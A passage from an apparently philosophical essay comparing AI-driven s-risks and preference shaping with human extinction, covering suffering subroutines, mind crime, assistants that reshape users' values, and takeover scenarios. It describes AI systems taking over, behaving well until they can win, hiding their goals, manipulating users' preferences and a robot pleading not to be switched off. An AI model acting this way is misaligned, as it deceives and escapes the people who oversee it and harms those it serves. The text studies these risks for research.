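A dying population can't suffer for long enough to reach the scale of an s-risk. If a population of ten billion neglected people halved every twenty years, they would live about 290 billion person-years in total before dying out, or about 8% of all the years humans have lived so far. This would be a horrifying end to human history, but it would involve far less suffering than all the years before it.

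Neglect would last longer if something kept people alive at a subsistence level. For example, an old law might require a government to provide every citizen with a bed and 2,000 calories a day, and the government might do so as cheaply as possible. Hunger today is a partial precedent. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that 795 million people went hungry while a third of all food was wasted, so deprivation can continue amid plenty without killing everyone affected.

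It is hard to say how badly such people would suffer. Sotala and Gloor cite a study in which slum-dwellers in Calcutta were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect, though the study mostly measured how people judged their lives rather than how often they felt bad. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could make virtual entertainment and pleasant drugs abundant even as necessities became scarce. People might then be fairly cheerful despite being hungry and powerless. Even if they were miserable, the number of people would limit the total suffering, as it does with compulsion.

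### Suffering that nobody minds

Factory farming shows how people can permit enormous suffering without wanting it. Hardly anyone who buys chicken wants the birds to suffer. Farmers crowd them together because it is cheap, and most customers never see the sheds. DiGiovanni uses slavery as another precedent. Except when punishing people, slaveholders generally did not set out to cause suffering, but they allowed it because they gave their victims so little moral consideration.

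Digital minds could also suffer. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might build vast numbers of simpler programs to work for it and use pain to direct them. Sotala and Gloor call such programs "suffering subroutines" and give a reason they might feel pain but little joy. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific responses, as when fear makes an animal flee, while positive emotions encourage play, which builds skills and friendships. A superintelligence that wanted its workers to do only one job might have no use for play, and so little reason to give them positive emotions.

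An AI might also run simulations so detailed that the creatures in them are conscious, which Bostrom calls "mind crime". For example, it could rerun the history of life many times, including the starvation and disease, to find out how often intelligence evolves. Simulated people could suffer in experiments on human psychology, or as characters in violent games.

This route reaches astronomical numbers most easily because the victims would be programs, so their number wouldn't depend on the human population. A data centre could copy a program in seconds, while a human takes years to grow up, so a single careless design could produce trillions of victims. The programs also wouldn't have to stay healthy enough to have children, a requirement that limits how badly a species can fare if it is to survive.

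Even a benevolent goal could lead to suffering on a vast scale. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. At that rate, a year's delay to design robots that can't suffer would lose about 3 × 10²¹ potential lives. A superintelligence whose goal was to maximize happiness, and which took the estimate literally, might send out robots that suffer if they were ready sooner than ones that can't.

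People might fail to stop this because AI had weakened their moral concern, or because they still cared but no longer made the decisions. Knox and colleagues suggest the first could happen if AI companions replaced many human relationships, because people would then hear less about other people's suffering and feel less social pressure to change their values. Movements against cruelty usually spread because people argue with their friends and embarrass their relatives, which an agreeable AI companion would not do.

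Knox and colleagues worry that AI companions could also have the opposite effect, making people too protective of machines that express fear or pain. In one experiment they cite, participants were more likely to leave a robot switched on if it objected to being turned off. The trial by Kirk and colleagues also supports this concern, since its warm models made people more inclined to think AI is conscious.

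But people may sympathise only with the machines they talk to, just as many people love their dogs but eat pigs. A program that schedules deliveries has no face or name to prompt sympathy. A company could also train its products to seem cheerful whether or not they were. People might then campaign for the rights of their AI companions but ignore the minds that run warehouses.

The writer Ben West argues, more hopefully, that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They accept cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want, so they will abandon it when something easier comes along. Industrial machines reduced the demand for forced labour, and meat grown from cells could do the same for factory farming. If digital workers that feel no pain are cheaper than ones that do, even an indifferent society will use them.

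That argument depends on painless minds costing little more to run than minds that suffer. If they cost perhaps 1% more, a society that cared about digital suffering would probably pay the difference or pass a law to make companies pay it, while an indifferent society would not. If they cost ten times as much, many societies would tolerate the suffering despite their concern, as people who dislike factory farming often still buy its products. Dulled concern would therefore make the most difference if preventing the suffering added a small cost.

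All of this assumes that digital minds can suffer, which DiGiovanni calls philosophically controversial. Someone who gives this assumption a 10% chance of being true can't give an s-risk among digital minds a higher chance. Sotala and Gloor add that the scale of the suffering depends on which kinds of minds can suffer. If very simple programs can, a careless AI will probably create many sufferers by accident, but if suffering requires a particular kind of model of oneself, there may be far fewer.

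It is uncertain whether computers can suffer, but animals can, and they could also reach astronomical numbers if people spread wildlife to other planets. DiGiovanni notes that people who value untouched nature might do this and leave the animals to predators and disease. Spreading wildlife would take far longer than copying a program, and the incentives may be weak, but a society indifferent to the animals' suffering would have less reason to hesitate.

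AI could also prevent much of this suffering. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence with good values could avoid creating minds that suffer and stop others from creating them. It might instead design minds that respond to differences between degrees of pleasure, an idea from the philosopher David Pearce.

Deciding whose values the AI should learn is difficult. If it learned them from the residents in the indifferent case, it would ignore the suffering as they do. People have often defended pain for reasons that now seem absurd. In Victorian London, some opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. For such reasons, DiGiovanni concludes that aligning AI with human intentions would not be enough to prevent s-risks.

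Sotala and Gloor therefore suggest research on backup goals, which would take over if an AI's main goal failed a safety check. A backup goal of minimising suffering could backfire if there were several superintelligences, because a rival could threaten to create suffering to get its way. A more modest backup goal might be to gain time for people to correct the mistake, though this would work only if they still recognised it as a mistake.

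### People edited to suit an AI

An AI might also care about people just enough to preserve them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI discuss this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence to have no such concern. But if it did, they think it would probably also want to edit people to suit its other preferences. Conservationists might similarly edit nature, for instance by removing the parasites that eat other animals alive.

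Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples, which they stress are not predictions. An AI might keep humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people came to resent them. It might let people develop but keep steering them towards its own strange tastes. Or it might satisfy every human desire, including spite and vengeance, and so "fill the world with pain and cruelty".

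Some of these futures involve little suffering. An AI that can edit people's tastes can presumably remove their misery too, and it might prefer cheerful humans, just as most owners prefer cheerful dogs. The result would be an s-risk only if the AI liked some human trait that makes people suffer, or didn't care whether they suffer. Dog breeding shows that this can happen, since people who love pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

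Still, vast suffering would arise this way only if a superintelligence defeated humanity, wanted people to exist and preferred a kind of person who suffers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence is unlikely to want flourishing people because they would not help it achieve most of the goals it might have. Suffering people would not help with most goals either, so the same argument suggests that an AI with alien goals would more likely leave no people at all.

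Almost getting the goals right could be worse than getting them entirely wrong. DiGiovanni points out that most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, whereas an AI that nearly shares human values treats happiness and suffering as important and may get them wrong. In 2019, a bug at OpenAI caused a harmless version of this problem by making a language model produce the text that people rated worst. Alteration could therefore become more likely as developers get closer to giving AI human values, until they succeed.

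The scale of the suffering depends on what kind of people the AI keeps. If it keeps ten billion altered humans on one planet, their suffering is limited in the same way as in the compulsive case. But Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that digitises human brains, and one that devotes only a billionth of the universe's resources to people. Sotala and Gloor mention the possibility of settling tens of millions of galaxies. Ten million galaxies with 100 billion stars each contain 10¹⁸ stars, and a billionth of those is a billion stars. If each star could support 10²⁵ minds, those billion stars would support 10³⁴ people. If the AI made even one in a trillion of them miserable, 10²² people would suffer, far more than an s-risk requires by any of the historical benchmarks.

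### Which routes need preference shaping

Compulsion requires preference shaping, because the craving is itself a changed preference. Neglect doesn't require it, since people who have lost the power to get food and housing can go without them whether or not AI has changed what they want. Changed preferences might make neglect last longer, though, if people were too absorbed in virtual worlds to organise against it. Neither route is likely to cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk as long as the victims are all humans on one planet.

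Alteration shapes preferences in the most direct way, but it has little to do with engaging products that gradually change their users. The AI gains control first and alters people afterwards, so alteration could happen even if premises 1 and 2 were both false. A powerful AI could also cause an s-risk without changing anyone's preferences, by killing everybody and then running painful simulations.

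That leaves indifference as the main route from engaging and helpful AI to an s-risk, but indifference doesn't strictly need preference shaping either. Factory farming grew to its present size without any influence from chatbots. A society that kept its present values might treat digital minds as it treats farmed animals, especially if those minds were useful and looked nothing like people.

Preference shaping matters here to the extent that it raises the risk of suffering. Suppose a society with today's moral concern has a 10% chance of letting digital minds suffer on an astronomical scale, and AI that dulls this concern raises the chance to 15%. Preference shaping then adds five percentage points. The other ten would be there anyway, and reducing them would require working directly on the treatment of digital minds.

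The added risk could be much larger if moral concern is likely to grow beyond its present level. People have extended moral consideration to many who once lacked it, and campaigners have won some protection for farmed animals. If that continued, the chance of permitting vast digital suffering might fall from 10% to 2% over a few generations. An AI that stopped this progress would leave the risk eight percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, even if it made no one more callous than they are now.

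People could also become indifferent to suffering without losing as much autonomy as in the contented case. They could run their own waterworks, argue well and choose their own careers while AI had dulled their concern for one class of victims. Conversely, an assistant could make every decision for the contented residents and still teach their children to care about digital minds. An s-risk by this route depends on whether anyone with the power to stop the suffering still wants to.

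## Comparison with human extinction

People trying to reduce the risks of AI have limited time and money, so they need to know whether preference shaping or extinction is the greater danger. The answer depends on how bad each outcome would be, how likely it is and how much anyone can do to prevent it. How each danger develops also matters, because a safeguard that would stop an AI takeover might not prevent a slow change in what people want.

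### How the two dangers develop

The table compares extinction through a takeover, as in MIRI's scenario, with preference shaping that ends in permanent dependence.

| | Extinction through takeover | Preference shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A very capable system with goals nobody intended | Many useful products, some of them trained to bring users back |
| Intent | The system works against people, though without malice | Nobody needs to intend it |
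| Speed | Possibly very fast once the system can win | Years to generations |
| Warning signs | Perhaps few, since the system behaves well until it can win | Many small ones, easy to mistake for customer satisfaction |
| Consent | Almost none | Most adults accept each step, but children don't choose their upbringing |
| Reversibility | None | Possible while enough people want to recover and know how |
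| Who could stop it | A few companies and governments, before anyone builds the system | Companies, lawmakers, schools and users, over a long period |

Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes that a catastrophe would be abrupt and caused by a superintelligent system. The system's influence would spread through every important part of society, and each gain would make the next one easier. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many different AI systems cause smaller disruptions. These disruptions affect one another and gradually weaken society, until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

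Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have polluted public debate, and AI assistants adapt their persuasion to how each person responds. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

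Preference shaping also builds up gradually, but it can do harm without a collapse. In the contented case, the residents have already lost their autonomy while the power stays on. But Kasirzadeh's account identifies a danger that even those residents would care about. They got through nine days without the network by waiting at home, but after nine months without it, in a world where nobody can run a waterworks unaided, most of them might be dead. Dependence can therefore raise the risk of extinction. It would also be easy for a misaligned AI to take over a town whose council approves whatever the assistants propose.

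One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. But the pandemic is evidence only that a disaster can spread worldwide, not that the damage would be permanent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* clarifies that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why scattered populations in very different circumstances would all fail to survive and adapt. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must likewise rule out recovery. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster doesn't establish either claim.

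For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends international control of advanced AI development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh instead recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole system. A network that monitored preference shaping would need unfamiliar measures, such as how many teenagers can plan a week without an AI assistant.

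### What alignment would fix

A takeover happens because an AI system acts against what people want. If developers could reliably align AI with its users' wishes, a system would stop when its users told it to, and this kind of takeover would fail. But in the contented case, nobody tells the assistants to stop, because they already do what their users want.

Alignment with users' wishes could even speed up preference shaping. People hand more decisions to an assistant they can trust, so they lose practice sooner. The assistant would also serve wishes it had helped to create. If Alice, the woman with health problems, now wants a burger, her assistant can follow either that wish or her earlier request to refuse it. Either way it does something she asked for, so developers can't work out which assistant to build from an instruction to do what the user wants.

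Alignment could also mean helping people live by motives they would endorse on reflection, while keeping their ability to reflect intact. An assistant that did this would not produce the contented case, but it would be much harder to build than an obedient one, and a company couldn't measure its success by counting thumbs-up ratings. Making AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, would not be enough to help people who see nothing to correct. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the opening essay of a series by the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests work on giving advanced AI good, reflective values as well as making it corrigible.

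Alignment would not be enough to prevent s-risks, partly because an AI that obeys its owner will also obey a cruel owner. DiGiovanni argues that alignment may not be necessary either, because developers who can't fully control an AI's goals might still manage the narrower task of keeping it from causing vast suffering. The Foundational Research Institute illustrates the difference with a toy example in which a superintelligent AI shuts itself down after a thousand years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, because the AI could kill everyone long before then, but it would prevent suffering from lasting millions of years.

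### Which outcome would be worse

To compare the outcomes, suppose extinction would happen within ten years, and each of the three test cases would begin two generations from now and last for thousands of years. Suppose also that the digital minds in the indifferent case vastly outnumber the humans.

A classical utilitarian adds up all happiness and subtracts all suffering, no matter who experiences it. By this measure, the contented case has a large positive total, and extinction has a total of about zero because nobody is left to feel anything. The compulsive case is below zero because its residents are miserable on balance, and the indifferent case is far below zero.

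Setting extinction at zero assumes that nothing worthwhile replaces humanity. If the AI systems that replaced us were conscious and very happy, a classical utilitarian might prefer them to the contented town. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. The philosopher Peter Singer accepted a similar conclusion about aliens in an exchange with the economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by a commenter on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025). Cowen imagined aliens who would do away with us but be happier on Earth than we are. When he said he didn't think he knew any utilitarians who would fight on the aliens' side, Singer replied that he was one.

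On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Whether the contented case is better than extinction depends on how much more. Suppose the residents have 50 hours of happiness for every hour of equally intense suffering. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness would prefer the town to an empty planet, but someone who gives it a hundred times the weight would not. On the strictest views, no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering, so even a few agonising deaths among the residents would make extinction the better outcome.

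Philosophers have long objected that the strictest views seem to recommend killing everyone painlessly. Someone who holds such a view can reply that killing people is wrong even if the resulting world would be better. But that reply is about what people may do, and it doesn't change how the view ranks the outcomes.

The view that happiness is simply the absence of suffering supports a more favorable judgment of the contented town, since its residents suffer so little. But *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* explains that such views don't count creating happy lives as a benefit, so they give no reason to bring the residents into existence.

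On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Extinction would be terrible for the billions of people it killed, but the people who would otherwise have been born are not victims, because they never exist. Such views also make it hard to say whom the assistants have made worse off in the contented case. The assistants influence who marries whom, so after two generations most residents would never have been born without them, and those residents are glad to be alive.

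On the strictest person-affecting view, only people alive today count. Extinction is then the worst outcome, because it would take decades of life from them, whereas the three test cases would begin after many of them had died. A broader version also counts future people and digital minds whose lives would be worse than nothing, which makes thousands of years in the compulsive case worse than extinction. DiGiovanni calls a closely related principle the Asymmetry, under which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

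People who value autonomy may also disagree about whether losing it is worse than extinction. If autonomy is one good among several, the contented town is better than an empty planet because it still has friendship and pleasure. The town might also regain its autonomy. Extinction would override the wishes of everyone who wants to go on living.

The ranking changes if a life without autonomy is bad in itself, and so bad that nothing else in it can compensate. It would then be better if the residents had never existed. Krook's claim that no reward can make up for losing autonomy doesn't show this, because Krook was comparing life under an AI's control with a free life. A person can think the free life much better and still prefer the contented town to extinction.

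| View | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Contented, extinction, compulsive, indifferent |
| Strict suffering-focused view | Extinction, contented, compulsive, indifferent |
| Person-affecting view that counts only people alive today | Contented and indifferent tied, compulsive, extinction |
| Person-affecting view that also counts miserable future lives | Contented, extinction, compulsive, indifferent |
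| Autonomy as one good among several | Contented, extinction, compulsive, indifferent |
| Lack of autonomy as an evil that nothing can outweigh | Extinction, contented, compulsive, indifferent |

The disagreement over the contented case is mostly about whether something bad in a life, such as pain or a lack of freedom, can outweigh everything good in it. The indifferent case comes last on all of these views except the one that counts only people alive today, because the digital minds that would suffer don't exist yet.

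### How likely each outcome is

The Foundational Research Institute's talk describes s-risks as the worst existential risks, but argues that this alone doesn't mean people should work on them first. "Worst" here refers only to how many beings would suffer and how badly. Priority also depends on probability, tractability (how much difference extra work would make) and neglectedness (how little work others are doing). If nobody could reduce s-risks, trying to do so would make no sense, however terrible they were.

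The talk also argues that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. They depend mainly on superintelligent AI, which people who fear extinction already expect, and on artificial minds that can suffer, which most current theories in the philosophy of mind allow. They don't require anyone to be cruel. The talk distinguishes this argument from Pascal's wager, in which hell is so bad that one should obey God however unlikely his existence is. The case for working on s-risks is supposed to rest on a probability worth taking seriously, based on what we know about science and history.

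But two outcomes can depend on the same technology and still differ in likelihood. A superintelligence could cause extinction just by being indifferent to people. For an s-risk, vast numbers of minds must also exist, be able to suffer, and go on suffering because nobody in power prevents it. If each of these conditions had a 50% chance given the ones before it, only one superintelligence in eight would cause an s-risk. An s-risk could also happen under AI that people control, which would raise its overall probability. In a later guide from the same organisation, DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

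In an online discussion of s-risks, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that they were about 100 times less likely than existential risks in general, and that the available ways to reduce them were perhaps ten times less effective. If both guesses are right, an s-risk would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as an existential risk for work on it to do as much good. Christiano was mainly concerned with suffering that some agent deliberately maximises, so his estimate of the likelihood may be too low for suffering that arises as a by-product, as in the indifferent case.

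Estimates of extinction risk also vary widely. MacAskill cites figures of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. MIRI's estimate is above 90%.

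Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, also reports Hubinger's estimate but worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, regards extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers such claims by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more.

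That survey is good evidence that the worry isn't confined to companies, but we can't use it to compare extinction with preference shaping, because the question covers both. A researcher who expected the contented case, with no deaths, could have given the same answer as one who expected a massacre. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill puts the risk a little below 20%, but his estimate is also too broad for this comparison, because it covers any event that locks humanity into a future of almost no value.

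### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much these disagreements matter. A good future is worth 100 points, extinction is worth 0, and an s-risk that comes true is worth −100 × w, where w is the weight on suffering. If w is 1, the suffering in the bad future counts as much as the happiness in the good one.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 1% chance of an s-risk. Two projects cost the same. One removes a hundredth of the extinction risk, cutting it from 10% to 9.9%. The other removes a hundredth of the s-risk, cutting it from 1% to 0.99%. With w = 1, a future in which humanity survives is worth 98 points on average (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100), and the projects gain:

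Extinction project: 0.1% × 98 = 0.098 points
S-risk project: 90% × 0.01% × 200 = 0.018 points

The 90% is the chance that humanity survives to face the s-risk. The 200 is the difference between a future worth −100 and one worth 100. The extinction project does more than five times as much good as the s-risk project.

With w = 9, survival is worth only 90 points on average, and replacing an s-risk with a good future gains 1,000. Both projects then gain 0.09 points. If e is the chance of extinction and s is the chance of an s-risk given survival, the s-risk project does more good whenever

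s × (1 + w) > e

The table shows how heavily someone must weight suffering before the s-risk project comes first.

| Chance of an s-risk if humanity survives | 1% chance of extinction | 10% chance of extinction | 90% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Above 9 | Above 99 | Above 899 |
| 1% | Any weight | Above 9 | Above 89 |
| 5% | Any weight | Above 1 | Above 17 |

People who agree about ethics can therefore still choose different projects. Someone who gives suffering and happiness equal weight should put the extinction project first if they accept MIRI's estimate and a 1% chance of an s-risk. If they accept the superforecasters' estimate instead, the projects are equally good at w = 0, and any weight on suffering favours the s-risk project. The weight can also stand for the amount of suffering. If an s-risk contained 100 times as much suffering as a good future contains happiness,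 the effect would be the same as a weight of 100.

Tractability can also change the result. In the middle cell of the table, s-risk work comes first if the weight is above 9. If that work were ten times less effective, as Christiano guessed, the weight would have to be above about 52.

A very high weight on suffering has the more disturbing implication that preventing extinction would do harm. With a 1% chance of an s-risk, this follows once the weight passes 99, because the average future in which humanity survives is then worse than extinction. With weights between 9 and 99 and a 10% chance of extinction, one should work on s-risks first but still hope that humanity survives.

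The example covers s-risks from every cause, but preference shaping might cause only some of them. If it accounts for a third, and the s-risk project works only on that third, the threshold in the middle cell rises from 9 to 24.

### Keeping options open

People who are unsure about ethics may prefer to postpone the choice. Later generations can think further about how much suffering matters, and act on what they learn, only if humanity survives. The value of being able to choose later is called option value, and MacAskill has argued on these grounds for preventing extinction first, even for someone whose best guess today is that s-risks matter more.

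The argument works well against a pandemic that could kill everyone, since the survivors would have much the same values and abilities as people today. It is weaker if the survivors no longer control the future. DiGiovanni replies that in futures with s-risks, typical human values tend to have lost control, just as they do in extinction. Powerful AI systems might have taken over, or people might have settled distant stars before thinking carefully about ethics. Civilizations that far apart would find it very hard to coordinate later.

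Preference shaping makes DiGiovanni's reply stronger. Option value requires people who can deliberate, want to, and have the power to act on their conclusions. The contented residents can't argue against a proposal, and the indifferent residents have learned not to mind the suffering they would need to stop. Preventing extinction would preserve few options if it led to a future like either town.

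The same reasoning also gives people who care about option value a reason to prevent preference shaping. MacAskill calls a good intermediate goal "viatopia", a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. In viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions after careful thought. A poor and quarrelsome world might be closer to viatopia than the contented town, because its people could still change course.

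### The case for better futures

Forethought's *Better Futures* series argues that people who care about the long term should focus more on how good the future is if humanity survives. *Introducing Better Futures* supposes that we have an 80% chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, and that if we do avoid one, we should expect only 10% of the value of the best feasible future.

Eliminating the first problem gains 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Eliminating the second gains 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much.

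On these figures, raising the expected quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a technical supplement by MacAskill and Phil Trammell, adds that preventing a catastrophe is worth less than it seems, because a world that needed saving is probably in bad shape. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would otherwise achieve 19% of the best feasible value. The badly run world has a 38% risk and would otherwise achieve 1%. Someone who averts a catastrophe then has a 95% chance of living in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth 1.9% of the best feasible value on average, rather than the 10% average across the two worlds.

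The contented case's place in this scheme depends on how far humanity spreads. "Surviving" here means avoiding any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. If the best feasible future fills many galaxies with happy minds, ten billion contented people who never leave Earth would achieve much less than 0.1% of its value. Forethought would then count their future, like extinction, as a failure to survive. If contented towns spread across the galaxies, humanity would have survived but might not have flourished.

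A participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could still be pleasant, such as our own world with all the harm and pain removed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Discussion Thread* (2025), considers existential risk from AI to be almost entirely about the value of futures in which "we" survive, using a sense of survival that includes futures in which every human dies.

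MacAskill accepts that the series is less useful to anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. With a 90% chance of catastrophe and the same 10% quality, the two problems are equally large. The argument also fails if humanity is very likely to reach a near-best future once it survives, as Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) acknowledges. MacAskill considers tractability the weakest point, because people may not know how to improve the future even if that is a much bigger problem than preventing catastrophe. A government can stockpile masks by itself, whereas rules for settling space or for the rights of AI systems may need international agreement.

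*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* also objects that part of the series models the value of the future by multiplying factors between zero and one, which can never give a negative result. But a future in which people mistreat digital minds could have negative value, and efforts to increase humanity's power would then be harmful. The critic thinks MacAskill shows how events this century could have permanent effects, but doesn't show that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. For example, a treaty on space signed today might prevent a better one that AI could help to write later.

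Preference shaping is relevant to both objections. It could contribute to a negative future by making people indifferent to suffering. The critic's list of permanent influences that MacAskill missed also includes people limiting the information they receive, small changes to each generation that eventually transform humanity, and the alignment of AI systems that help people make decisions. All three could happen in the contented town. Protecting people's ability to reconsider their values may also be safer than promoting particular values, because it requires fewer predictions about which values will turn out to be right.

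Even without any suffering, preference shaping could deserve more attention than extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 40% chance that the future resembles the contented case. Suppose also that one project can reduce the first risk by a hundredth of its size, and another can do the same for the second. The second project does more good if the contented future has lost more than a quarter of the value of a free one. A hedonist who thinks the contented residents have lost nothing would give that project no value, while someone who thinks they have lost half of what makes life worthwhile would rank it well above the extinction project. These two people could agree on every probability and disagree only about how much the residents have lost.

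Some projects would reduce both dangers. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* gives the examples of pausing AI development, which would allow more time to prepare for many kinds of risk, and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. A whistleblower could reveal that a model is hiding its goals, or that a company knows its chatbot makes teenagers less able to cope without it. Other projects help with only one danger. Defences against AI-designed diseases could prevent extinction but would not affect what the survivors want. Although limits on companion chatbots for children could help a generation grow up independent, they would not stop a superintelligence from killing everyone to use the planet for another purpose.
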